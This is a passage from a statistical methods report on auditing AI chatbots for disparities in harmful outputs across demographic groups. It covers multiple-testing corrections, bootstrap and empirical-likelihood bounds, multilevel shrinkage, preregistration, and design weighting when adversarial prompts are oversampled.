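The 5% is also an average over many audits, so the share of false flags in a particular list can be higher or lower. If no group differs from the baseline, every flag is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate.

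None of the methods would flag a group in the eight-group audit used throughout this report. If we treat the overall rate of 10.5% as known, the smallest p-value is 0.08, for group G, which had 3 harmful outputs in 10 prompts, so the evaluator would flag nothing even without a correction.

### When groups overlap

An audit might run separate tests for women, older women and older Black women, so some prompts count towards all three results. Bonferroni and Holm still work, because the chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the chances for each test, however the tests depend on each other.

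The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the p-values are independent or have a form of positive dependence, in which a low p-value for one group makes low p-values for the others more likely. Testing every pair of groups can break this condition. For example, if group B gets unlucky prompts, B is more likely to look worse than A, but C is less likely to look worse than B. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence. It divides every cut-off by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$, which is 3.6 for 20 tests. The cut-off for the smallest p-value is then 0.0007, which is stricter than Bonferroni.

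Overlap also affects how to read the false discovery rate. If a model treats older women badly, the procedure may flag women, older women and older Black women. All three flags may be correct, but they mostly reflect one problem. They also increase the total number of flags, which allows more false alarms about unrelated groups at the same false discovery rate.

### Bootstrap bounds for every group at once

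Corrections based only on the number of groups don't account for how much the groups overlap. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to do this. Their method bounds every group's disparity and is designed to give a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct together.

The evaluator resamples the whole dataset many times. In each resample, they measure how far every group's disparity moves from its observed value, scale these errors by group size, and record the largest. The 95th percentile of these largest errors, $t^*$, sets the margin for all the groups. Two groups that share most of their prompts tend to have similar errors in each resample, so testing both widens the margin only slightly.

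Very small groups would dominate the largest errors, so the method treats them differently. Let $\pi_G$ be group $G$'s share of the data, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of all the scores, and $\pi_*$ a minimum share, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% in their experiments. With their recommended settings, the margin is

$$t^*\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi_G}} \ \text{ if } \pi_G \ge \pi_*, \qquad t^*\,\frac{\sigma\,\pi_*^{3/2}}{\pi_G^2} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

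Above the minimum share, halving a group's size widens its margin by the usual 41%. Below it, halving the size quadruples the margin, so the bounds for tiny groups soon become too wide to be useful.

The guarantee holds only for large samples. In tests on artificial data with 100 to 400 observations in total, bounds meant to be all correct at once 90% of the time were all correct 81% to 87% of the time. With 1,600 observations, they were all correct 88% to 91% of the time.

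Cherian and Candès instead use Benjamini–Hochberg to flag individual groups, because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a false assurance of fairness. They prove that it controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the groups don't overlap or if each score is 0 or 1, as in an audit with yes-or-no verdicts. The proof also assumes that the evaluator knows the reference rate in advance. In their tests on US census data, the false discovery rate stayed well below its 10% limit even when they estimated the reference rate from the same data.

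They applied the method to COMPAS risk scores for 6,781 defendants in roughly fifty overlapping groups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders who had a high-risk score) was more than five percentage points above average. Earlier work had found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. The method traced this disparity mainly to younger Black defendants, but it also flagged nearly every other group of people under 25, which suggests that high false positive rates affect young defendants more generally.

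However, their p-values come from a normal approximation, which works poorly for small groups. For seven harmful outputs in 20 prompts, the usual standard error gives a p-value of about 0.0095, while the exact value is 0.0024. The approximate value is larger because, like the textbook interval, it uses the noise at the observed rate of 35%, which is greater than the noise at the 10% baseline. With the approximation, a group would need nine harmful outputs to pass the Bonferroni cut-off, and the chance of detecting a 30% rate would fall from 39% to 11%. An evaluator who knows the baseline can avoid this by applying Benjamini–Hochberg to exact binomial p-values.

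### Empirical likelihood

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, give every observation a weight, keeping the weights as equal as possible while making the group's weighted average match a proposed value. The more unequal the weights have to be, the less plausible that value is. This method uses neither resampling nor standard errors.

With yes-or-no verdicts and a known baseline, this reduces to a familiar binomial likelihood ratio:

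$$T = 2n\left[\hat p\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{p_0} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

In large samples, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if the group has the baseline rate. For seven harmful outputs in 20, this gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0013, about half the exact figure. Empirical likelihood therefore flags groups of this size slightly too often, while the normal approximation flags them far too rarely.

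In simulations, the empirical-likelihood regions contained the true disparities of all groups simultaneously 94% to 95% of the time, against a target of 95%. The regions from Cherian and Candès's simplest bootstrap method did so 89% to 93% of the time. The smallest groups had about 200 observations, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform with groups of ten or twenty.

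Tang and colleagues also declare a model fair if the test finds no significant disparity. This is a serious mistake in small audits because an evaluator could almost guarantee a certificate of fairness by collecting very few prompts. Cherian and Candès issue a certificate only if there is evidence that the disparity is below a stated limit, so a lack of data can't produce one.

### Allowing a tolerance

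With enough prompts, a test will detect a disparity of a tenth of a percentage point, which may be too small to matter. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore tests whether the disparity exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. In its analysis of COMPAS, high-risk labels were correct more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, by at least 2.5 percentage points with 90% confidence. This is enough to conclude that the disparity exceeds a tolerance of one point, but not that it exceeds a tolerance of three.

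A tolerance makes small groups even harder to flag. With a five-point tolerance in the 20-group audit, the evaluator has to show that a group's rate is above 15%. That takes seven harmful outputs in an ordinary 5% test and nine with a Bonferroni correction. The corrected test would detect a true rate of 30% only 11% of the time.

The paper offers a strict test for formal findings and two more sensitive ones for early warnings. One simulation applied the tests, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, to 26 groups of about 38 observations each. When half the groups exceeded the tolerance by a moderate amount, the strict test found 19% of them, and on average 4% of its flags were false. The most sensitive test found 58%, and on average 16% of its flags were false. But when every group was exactly at the tolerance, the most sensitive test flagged at least one group in 90% of audits, compared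 with 5% for the strict test.

Part of the early-warning tests' extra sensitivity is noise. These tests add a component that compares two random halves of the same group, which contains no information about whether the model treats that group worse. This component gives each group about a 5% chance of an alert even when there is no disparity. An evaluator who wants more alerts can instead use the strict test with a higher error rate, which flags additional groups that mostly have high observed rates.

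### How small is too small to test?

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate the size below which this happens. They compare the rate of favourable decisions inside a group with the rate outside it. If there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group, they use a standard normal test. Otherwise, they check whether a 95% Bayesian interval for the difference includes zero.

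If 90% of people overall get a negative decision, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can show that it is at a disadvantage, even if every member gets a negative decision. The probability that all $n$ members get negative decisions by chance is $0.9^n$, which falls to about 2.5%, the usual limit for one side of a 5% test, when $n = 35$. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, the minimum rises to 64.

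For rare harms, this limit applies to groups that the model treats unusually well. At a baseline harm rate of 10%, an evaluator needs 35 clean outputs in a row to show that a group's rate is lower, so H's ten clean outputs are too few. Showing that a group's rate is higher can take far fewer prompts, because two harmful outputs out of two would already be surprising.

Ferrara and colleagues also tested classifiers on 20 random splits of the data. For one small group in COMPAS, a fixed rule that flags any gap above ten points found a violation in about half the splits, while their test gave the same answer every time. Their test also detected gaps below ten points in large groups. But it can flag very small groups too easily. When 30% of people overall get a negative decision, the test flags a group of ten if at least six get one. This happens by chance 4.7% of the time, nearly twice the intended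 2.5%. The test also checks one group at a time, so an evaluator with many groups still needs to correct for the number of groups.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the intervals from this test into a score, called *significant excess*. It is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the disparity's interval, or zero if the interval includes zero:

$$\text{excess} = \begin{cases}\max(0,\ \text{lower limit}) & \text{if the observed disparity is positive or zero}\\ \max(0,\ -\text{upper limit}) & \text{if it is negative}\end{cases}$$

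For example, the observed gap between G and A is 20 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 50.5, so its significant excess is 0.2 points. If G had the same 30% rate in 100 prompts, the excess would be 10.5 points. The significant excess is more informative than a yes-or-no flag, but it depends on both the size of the disparity and the amount of data, so a developer could lower it by testing fewer prompts.

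The intervals used in the average score aren't corrected for the number of groups. The paper applies Benjamini–Hochberg only when counting violations. It also uses a related measure of evidence in training, so that a classifier isn't penalised for disparities that may be noise. The paper acknowledges that training may therefore do little to reduce a real disparity in a small group.

### Do multilevel models make correction unnecessary?

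All these corrections leave the estimates unchanged but require stronger evidence of a difference. G's rate would still appear as 30%, with a wider interval. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that two groups almost never have exactly the same true rate, so the chance of a false alarm when there is no difference is the wrong thing to control. They consider it more important to avoid getting the direction of a difference wrong or greatly misjudging its size. A multilevel model reduces both errors by moving the noisy estimates closer together.

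Shrinkage also reduces the number of significant differences. Suppose every group has standard error $s$, and the true rates have standard deviation $\tau$. The usual z-score for comparing groups $j$ and $k$ is their difference divided by its standard error. In the multilevel model, it becomes

$$z = \frac{\hat p_j - \hat p_k}{\sqrt2\,s}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/\tau^2}}$$

The difference shrinks by a factor of $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$, but its standard deviation shrinks only by the square root of that factor, so the ratio of the difference to its standard deviation falls. If $\tau$ equals $s$, the ordinary z-score has to reach 2.77 instead of 1.96, about the same as with a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons. Unlike the Bonferroni threshold, this one depends on how much the groups vary, not on how many there are, so adding groups doesn't change it if $\tau$ and $s$ stay the same.

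Gelman and colleagues tested this with simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. They drew the true effects from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, used standard errors of 9 to 18 points, and compared all 28 pairs of schools. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of 1,000 simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. The multilevel model found at least one in 5% of simulations, and 89% of its significant differences were in the right direction. When the true differences were larger, 3% of comparisons were significant under the multilevel model and 12% under ordinary tests, and the direction was right for 96% and 86% of them, respectively.

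A multilevel model can also be more sensitive than a correction. For maths scores in US states, where the real differences are large compared with the noise, it supported more confident comparisons than a false discovery rate correction did.

If the statistical model is right, its probabilities remain valid even after the evaluator picks the worst-looking groups. Suppose the evaluator flags each group that has at least a 95% probability of being above the baseline. Each flag then has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so on average no more than 5% of the flags are false. This controls the false discovery rate without a separate correction.

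But the simulations drew the true effects from the same normal distribution that the model assumed. A less favourable case has thousands of groups with 20 prompts each, and a true harm rate of 10% for 95% of the groups and 30% for the rest. The model can estimate the overall mean (11%) and the spread (4.4 points) almost perfectly, but the true rates are far from normally distributed.

| Rule | Harmful outputs needed | Share of 30% groups detected | Share of flags that are false |
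|---|---|---|---|
| Normal multilevel model, 95% probability of being above 10% | 6 | 58% | 27% |
| Beta-binomial model, 95% probability of being above 10% | 7 | 39% | 10% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 8 | 23% | 3% |

Under the normal model, at most 5% of flags should be false, but 27% are. The model assumes that the rates are spread smoothly around 11%, so it underestimates how many groups have exactly the baseline rate. A model that included the two kinds of group would be stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg and require nine harmful outputs to flag a group. The problem is therefore the assumed distribution, not shrinkage itself. With only twenty groups, though, an evaluator is unlikely to learn the right distribution from the data.

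Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies more on the model. They might also reply that the normal model detects far more of the badly treated groups, and that this is worth the extra false alarms for many purposes. That preference is reasonable, but readers who see "95% probability" beside a group's name will expect such statements to be right 95% of the time.

Shrinkage also doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm for any particular group, or for the whole audit when the true rates are fixed. Benjamini–Hochberg needs valid p-values and suitable dependence between them, but doesn't need the groups' true rates to follow any distribution. That is a strong argument for using it to produce a published list of names. The multilevel model is more useful for estimating how badly the audited model treats each group, because a multiple-testing correction doesn't remove the winner's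 curse from the estimates.

### Naming employers

An audit can use both. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 of the largest US employers. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each firm, in different counties. For each job, they sent four applications with distinctively Black names and four with distinctively white names. They randomly assigned the fictitious applicants' sex, age and other characteristics.

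Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The 2.1-point gap has a standard error of 0.17 points because it combines all the firms. With the same noise per application, a single firm with 1,000 applications would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, roughly three-quarters of the average gap.

Kline and colleagues subtracted the sampling noise from the variation between firms, which left a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. They also estimated the spread from the covariance between firms' gaps in different waves of applications. Errors in separate waves are independent, so noise doesn't inflate this estimate. It was 1.7 points, close to the first. Evaluators could check a chatbot audit the same way by running it in several batches of new prompts.

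The spread can matter even when the average gap is close to zero. Men and women had almost the same contact rate overall, but the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across firms, because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

To study individual firms, they used empirical Bayes with a flexible distribution estimated from the data, and assumed that no firm discriminates against white applicants. A fifth of the firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. US law prohibits any racial discrimination, however small, and a firm with a high estimate could still have a true gap of exactly zero. So they also tested each firm, limiting the false discovery rate to 5%. The tests flagged 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, of which about one is expected to be a false accusation.

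Their later paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), grades the firms instead of testing each one against zero. It limits the expected share of mistakes in the grades, using a measure modelled on the false discovery rate. One version counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones.

Accusing a single employer of discrimination takes stronger evidence than showing that discrimination exists in a labour market. In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) studied individual job openings and estimated that about 17% of employers discriminated by race. They calculated that ten applications per job would catch 7% to 10% of the discriminators while falsely accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others. Since most employers don't discriminate, even this error rate could make up to 12% of the accusations false. An audit of many groups has the same problem when the model treats most of them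 alike.

### Choices that nobody reports

A correction accounts only for the tests the evaluator counts. Suppose an evaluator measures stereotyping, refusals and tone for the same 20 groups, and each measure has a 10% baseline. That makes 60 tests, so Bonferroni would require eight harmful outputs instead of seven. If the evaluator corrects for only 20 tests and publishes whichever measure gives a striking result, the chance of a false alarm rises from under 5% to about 13%, assuming the three measures are independent.

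A developer who wants a clean result can exploit the same freedom. If one group's true rate is 30% on all three measures, each corrected test detects it 39% of the time. If the tests are again assumed independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one misses it, and the developer could report only that measure. Ferrara and colleagues warn about such selective reporting and ask auditors to publish every metric they tested.

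The choice of reference rate can also change whether a result counts as significant. G's result has a p-value of 0.08 when compared with the overall rate of 10.5%, but 0.04 when compared with group B's observed rate of 8%, treated as if it were exact. An evaluator who tried both and reported only the second could call the disparity significant.

The evaluator may make such choices without intending to deceive anyone. Gelman and colleagues discuss a study in which very attractive parents had daughters 52% of the time, compared with 44% for everyone else (p = 0.015). The survey rated attractiveness on a five-point scale, and the researcher could have divided the scale differently or used other waves of the survey. Gelman and colleagues count 20 plausible comparisons, which would lower the Bonferroni cut-off to 0.0025. They usually oppose such corrections but accept that one might be reasonable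 here, because real differences in sex ratios are tiny. In their preferred Bayesian analysis, the probability that the effect was positive was only 58%.

*Preregistration* makes it easier to check how many tests were run. Before generating any outputs, the evaluator publishes a dated plan that lists the groups, metrics, references, tolerance and correction. They can still run other analyses afterwards if they label them as exploratory. A plan doesn't make a weak test more sensitive, and a vague plan ("we will examine relevant demographic groups") leaves most of the choices open.

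When evaluators don't know in advance which groups to test, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data, using one part to find suspicious groups and the other to test them. Chatbot evaluators can often write new prompts instead, which avoids splitting a group's 20 prompts into two very small samples. For example, they could flag every group with at least five harmful outputs in 20, then retest each flagged group on 20 new prompts and report a difference only if at least five outputs are harmful again. In the 20-group audit, this keeps the chance of any false alarm below 4% and detects a group with a true rate of 30% in 58% of audits, compared with 39% for Bonferroni. If no group differs from the baseline, the retests add about 17 prompts per audit on average.

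## Design weights when prompts are sampled by stratum

The estimates and tests so far treat each group's prompts as a random sample from the population the evaluator cares about. But harm is rare in ordinary use, so evaluators often add many adversarial prompts, written to provoke it. If half the prompts are adversarial, the raw mean estimates how the model would behave on average if half of all users were trying to make it misbehave.

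A survey statistician would address unequal sampling before considering shrinkage or testing. A harm rate describes a particular population of prompts, and oversampling one kind of prompt changes that population. Evaluators can correct for this by recording each prompt's probability of being sampled and weighting its result by the inverse of that probability. OpenAI used a cruder correction in its test with male and female names, dividing the score on hard prompts by ten. That works for every group only if hard prompts raise every group's rate tenfold.

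### Three weighted estimators

A *stratum* is a part of the prompt population that the evaluator samples separately. A prompt's *sampling probability*, $\pi_i$, is its chance of entering the sample, and its *design weight*, $1/\pi_i$, is the number of prompts in the population that it represents. Suppose a chatbot's logs contain 1,000 prompts about group G, 50 of them adversarial, and the evaluator draws five adversarial prompts and five ordinary ones. The sampling probability is 5/50 for an adversarial prompt and 5/950 for an ordinary one, so their weights are 10 and 190.

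The *Horvitz–Thompson* estimator adds up the weights of the harmful outputs and divides by the population size, $N$. With $y_i = 1$ for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, it is

$$\hat p_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

It is unbiased, because a prompt that enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$ and then counts $1/\pi_i$ times contributes $y_i$ on average. If the evaluator decides on each prompt by a separate random draw, its variance is

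$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}\,y_i^2$$

With separate draws, the number of prompts from each stratum also varies by chance. If the sample included seven ordinary prompts instead of five, the weights would add up to 1,380, and a model that did harm every time would get an estimated harm rate of 138%.

The *Hájek* estimator fixes this by dividing by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of by $N$. Its approximate variance uses $(y_i - p)^2$ in place of $y_i^2$, so that variance is zero when every output has the same verdict. The estimator has a small bias, and *Worth Weighting?* (Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for it. With ten prompts and harm rates of 60% on adversarial prompts and zero on ordinary ones, the bias is about half a percentage point.

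The *stratified* estimator applies when the evaluator fixes the number of prompts from each stratum in advance. If stratum $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of the population and has $n_h$ sampled prompts, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat p_{st} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat p_{st}) = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

In this design all three estimators give the same answer.

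Weights can't represent prompts that had no chance of selection. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, give the example of households without internet access in a web survey. A sample of English prompts has the same problem if half the users write in Spanish. In many audits, someone writes the prompts instead of sampling them from logs. Evaluators can still weight each type of prompt to its share of real use, but they have to assume that the written prompts resemble the ones users send.

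### When the groups are the strata

When the evaluator samples each group separately, with equal probabilities inside each group, every prompt in a group has the same weight. The weights cancel, so the group's rate is its raw mean. Weighting can still change the overall rate. In the invented audit, the unweighted overall rate is 10.5%, but 43% of the prompts are about group A only because the evaluator used 200 prompts for that group. If all eight groups are equally common in real use, the weighted overall rate is 11.9%.

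The disparity between G and the overall rate therefore falls from 19.5 points to 18.1, with no change to G's own 30%. An evaluator who shrinks towards the overall rate would also have a new target. With a $\tau$ of 3.2 points, it would raise G's estimate by about 1.3 points and A's by less than half a point. (The weights in the shrinkage formula measure precision and have nothing to do with sampling probabilities.)

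Weighting raises the standard error of the overall rate from 1.4 points to 2.3, because G and H, with ten prompts each, now count as much as A.

### Oversampling risky prompts within groups

Now suppose that half the prompts for A and G are adversarial, and that adversarial prompts make up 5% of real use.

| Group | Adversarial prompts | Ordinary prompts | Raw mean | Weighted to real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
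| A | 16/100 | 4/100 | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| G | 3/5 | 0/5 | 30.0% | 3.0% |

A's weighted rate is $0.05 \times 16\% + 0.95 \times 4\% = 4.6\%$, and G's is $0.05 \times 60\% + 0.95 \times 0\% = 3\%$. Weighting changes G's rate from three times A's to about two thirds of it. Dividing both raw means by ten would have left G's rate at three times A's.

Neither shrinkage nor more data fixes this kind of error. *Pseudo-Bayesian unit level modeling for small area estimation under informative sampling* (2023) notes that the standard model-based estimate for a small area is not design-consistent unless sampling probabilities are constant within each area. So as the evaluator adds prompts in the same half-and-half mix, the estimate approaches the rate for that mix instead of the rate in real use.

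Weighting also costs precision. Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so G's can be 0.1 for adversarial prompts and 1.9 for ordinary ones. G's effective sample size is then $10^2/18.1$, or about 5.5, because its five ordinary prompts carry 95% of the weight. A's 200 prompts have an effective sample size of about 110. The formula assumes that verdicts are equally variable in every stratum, so it is only a guide.

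The reversal is weak evidence that G fares better. It depends on all five of G's ordinary prompts producing harmless outputs, which would happen 82% of the time if G's ordinary rate were 4%, the same as A's, and 33% of the time if it were 20%. One harmful output among the five would have raised G's weighted rate from 3% to 22%. The standard error calculated from the observed rates is only 1.1 points because, as with group H, the variance formula treats an observed rate of zero as having no uncertainty. Replacing G's zero with A's ordinary rate raises the standard error to 8.4 points, much larger than the 1.6-point gap between the groups.

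The audit has better evidence of a difference on adversarial prompts. If G's true rate on them were 16%, as for A, five prompts would produce three or more harmful outputs about 3% of the time. Publishing only the weighted rates would hide this, so the table should also include the rates for each stratum.

The reversal also depends on the assumed mix, because G has the lower weighted rate only if adversarial prompts make up less than 8.3% of use. The two groups may also have different mixes. If 10% of real prompts about G are adversarial, because more people try to attack that group, G's weighted rate is 6.0%. Using one mix for both groups compares how the model treats them under the same conditions, while using each group's own mix also includes differences in how users behave.

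Sometimes the weights aren't worth their cost. Miratrix and colleagues study survey experiments, which compare two versions of a question in an unrepresentative sample. Let $\Delta_i$ be the effect of the change on person $i$, and $\bar\pi$ the average sampling probability. The bias from leaving out the weights is

$$\text{Cov}\left(\frac{\pi_i}{\bar\pi},\ \Delta_i\right)$$

This is zero if the effect is unrelated to a person's chance of selection. In experiments run by the polling firm YouGov, Miratrix and colleagues found that unweighted effects did not differ substantially from weighted ones and were more precise. A matched audit has the same structure, with $\Delta_i$ as the gap between two groups on prompt $i$. If the gap is about the same on adversarial and ordinary prompts, the evaluator can ignore the weights. Here the gap between G and A is 44 points on one kind of prompt and −4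 on the other, so leaving out the weights changes the overall gap by almost 22 points.

### How many prompts to draw from each stratum

*Proportional* allocation gives each stratum its population share of the prompts, and *equal* allocation gives every stratum the same number. *Neyman* allocation, from 1934, minimises the variance of the overall rate. If a single verdict in stratum $h$ has standard deviation $S_h$, one more prompt there reduces the variance by

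$$\frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)}$$

Giving each prompt in turn to the stratum with the largest reduction leads to sample sizes proportional to $W_hS_h$. Large strata and unpredictable strata get more prompts. Here are the results for A's 200 prompts, taking its observed rates as the true ones:

| Allocation | Adversarial / ordinary | Standard error, rate in real use | Standard error, adversarial rate |
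|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 / 100 | 1.87 points | 3.7 points |
| Proportional | 10 / 190 | 1.47 points | 11.6 points |
| Neyman | 18 / 182 | 1.45 points | 8.6 points |

Oversampling adversarial prompts is useful for studying behaviour under attack, but it is a poor way to estimate harm in ordinary use. The best design for that estimate barely improves on proportional allocation, because adversarial prompts are too small a share of use to contribute much variance.

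The same conflict arises between groups. Suppose the sample sizes in the invented audit match the groups' shares of real use, and every true rate is 10.5%. The audit is then already both a proportional and a Neyman design. Its standard error is 1.4 points for the overall rate but 9.7 points for G's rate. Giving every group 58 prompts would reduce G's standard error to 4.0 points and raise the overall one to 2.1. An evaluator who wants to compare groups should choose equal sample sizes despite the larger overall error.

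Evaluators don't know $S_h$ before they test, and an estimate from a small pilot can be badly wrong. G's five clean ordinary outputs give an estimated standard deviation of zero, so Neyman allocation would assign every further prompt to the adversarial stratum, even though nearly all the uncertainty is in the ordinary one. In simulations with rare errors, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026, *TS-Neyman*) found that always sampling the stratum with the largest estimated gain produced a mean squared error 5 to 79 times that of the ideal allocation, while equal allocation produced one at most 1.5 times the ideal. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites Cai and Rafi (2024), who showed that a small pilot can make estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced design.

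Morikawa and colleagues' own method allows for the uncertainty. Before each new prompt, it draws a plausible variance for every stratum from a distribution that is wide when the stratum has little data, and then samples the stratum with the largest gain under those draws. The variance drawn for a stratum with five clean outputs will sometimes be high, so that stratum keeps getting prompts. In the same simulations, the method stayed within about 15% of the ideal. But they warn that any method aimed at a single average can give few prompts to small groups, and recommend a minimum number of prompts for each group.

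### Saving human labels

Stratified sampling can also help when outputs are plentiful and human verdicts are expensive. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, set out the steps for image classifiers:

1. Predict how likely the classifier is to be right on each image, using its own confidence or that of a stronger model.
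2. Group images with similar predictions into strata (ten in the experiments).
3. Sample from each stratum and have people label the sampled images.
4. Estimate accuracy with Horvitz–Thompson, or with a *difference estimator*, which averages the predictions for all images and adds a weighted average of the prediction errors on the labelled ones.

For a simple average, the difference estimator is the same as the prediction-powered inference that Arawjo recommends for correcting a judge model.

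The gains from stratified sampling depend on how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. If the separation is perfect, every stratum is uniform and a few labels are enough. Stratified sampling was about ten times as efficient as simple random sampling on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects. It was about five times as efficient on photographs of cars, and no better on a set of video-game frames. Proportional allocation was never worse than simple random sampling, but Neyman allocation sometimes was, because it gave too few labels to images on which the model was confidently wrong. Adjusting the predictions to match observed accuracy mostly solved this, but the experiments used half of each dataset for the adjustment, which an evaluator short of labels couldn't do. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default.

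Gains have been smaller for language models. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller model to answer every question ten times, then groups the questions into five strata by how much those answers disagree in meaning. Strata with more disagreement get more labels. Across four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than simple random sampling to reach the same precision. In one set of experiments, proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error by about 9% on average, the new method by 16%, and ideal Neyman allocation by 17%.

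Liu and colleagues avoid the pilot problem by adding 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5. No question is then more than 1.67 times as likely to be selected as any other, which limits the effect of a bad prediction. All their benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Harm verdicts on open-ended text are noisier, and it is unknown whether the savings carry over to them.

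An audit could stratify outputs by the judge model's estimated probability of harm, so that people label more of the doubtful ones. If there are only ten prompts about group G, people should label the outputs for all ten.

### Weights inside a multilevel model

Weighting corrects the mix but leaves small groups noisy, while multilevel models steady small groups but ignore how the evaluator sampled the prompts. The obvious way to combine them is a *weighted pseudo-likelihood*. An ordinary model adds up the log-probability of every verdict, and the weighted version multiplies each of these by its prompt's weight. With $u_g$ for the effect of group $g$ and $\phi$ for the distribution of group effects, the evaluator maximises

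$$\sum_g \log \int \exp\Bigl(\sum_j w_{gj}\log f(y_{gj}\mid u_g)\Bigr)\,\phi(u_g)\,du_g$$

Multiplying every weight by ten changes the estimates in this model, although it wouldn't in a regression without group effects. Here, a weight of 190 has the same effect as 190 separate prompts with the same verdict. The weights of G's ten prompts add up to 1,000, so in the earlier shrinkage example, where a group's own rate had a weight of $n/(n+95)$, the model would give G's rate a weight of 91% instead of 10%. G's rate would hardly shrink, and much of the sampling noise would appear as real differences between groups.

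Lumley and Huang (2023), in *Linear mixed models for complex survey data*, show how large this error can be. They simulated clusters of ten people and sampled two or six from each, with selection unrelated to the outcome. Unscaled weights overestimated one between-cluster variance by about 8.5, while two methods of rescaling the weights were off by about 0.01 or less. A newer method that builds the likelihood from pairs of observations was also nearly unbiased, but its standard error for that variance was more than twice that of an unweighted model. When the paper was written, nobody knew how to use this newer method to estimate the individual group effects, which an auditor needs most.

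The two common ways to rescale make each group's weights add up to either its sample size (10 for G) or its effective sample size (5.5). *Fitting multilevel models in complex survey data with design weights* (Carle, 2009) reviews simulations of both. Scaling to sample size usually worked better for averages and regression coefficients, and scaling to effective sample size for the between-group variance, but no method was best in every case. Carle advises fitting the model both ways and also without weights, and investigating any differences in the conclusions. If rescaling isn't possible, leaving out the weights is better than using them raw. The choice hardly mattered in Carle's own data on children's health insurance, but each state had about 750 children, and bias in the simulations was largest in small groups.

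Even after rescaling, the weighted formula isn't a genuine likelihood, because it ignores dependence between observations and variation in the weights. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) points this out, and it means the standard errors need a separate correction. *Pseudo Bayesian Mixed Models under Informative Sampling* (2019) shows that if the evaluator also samples the groups or templates themselves with unequal probabilities, both the verdicts and the distribution of group effects need weights.

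### Poststratification

Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, prefers to keep weights out of the model. The evaluator includes everything that affected selection as a predictor, estimates a rate for every combination of group and prompt type, and then averages those rates to the target mix:

$$\hat p_g = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_{gh}$$

This is *poststratification*. If each $\hat p_{gh}$ is a raw mean, the result is the stratified estimate, 3.0% for G. If the estimates come from a multilevel model, those for small cells also use data from other cells.

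It matters a great deal which cells the estimates borrow from. A model that treated G's adversarial and ordinary prompts as exchangeable might pull both rates halfway to G's raw mean of 30%, giving 45% and 15%. The poststratified rate would then be 16.5%, losing half of the correction for oversampling. This happens because, as Gelman shows, shrinking the cell estimates towards each other is roughly the same as shrinking their weights towards 1, which is equivalent to no weighting.

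A model with an effect for prompt type compares groups on the same type of prompt. Suppose other groups have average rates of 16% on adversarial prompts and 4% on ordinary ones, with between-group spreads of 10 and 3 points. G's adversarial rate then shrinks from 60% to 28%, and its ordinary rate rises from zero to 3.6%. The poststratified rate is 4.8%, slightly above A's 4.6%, so the reversal disappears. If the assumed spreads are right, its uncertainty is about 2.7 points, compared with 8.4 for the stratified estimate.

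Gelman's paper begins, "Survey weighting is a mess." He objects that constructing weights requires many arbitrary choices, such as which variables to use and when to trim extreme values, and that it is unclear how to use weights for anything more complicated than an average. In his *Rejoinder* (2007) to the published replies, he adds that weighting can't handle empty cells. If the audit had no ordinary prompts about G, weighting could not estimate the behavior on them, but a statistical model could at least predict it.

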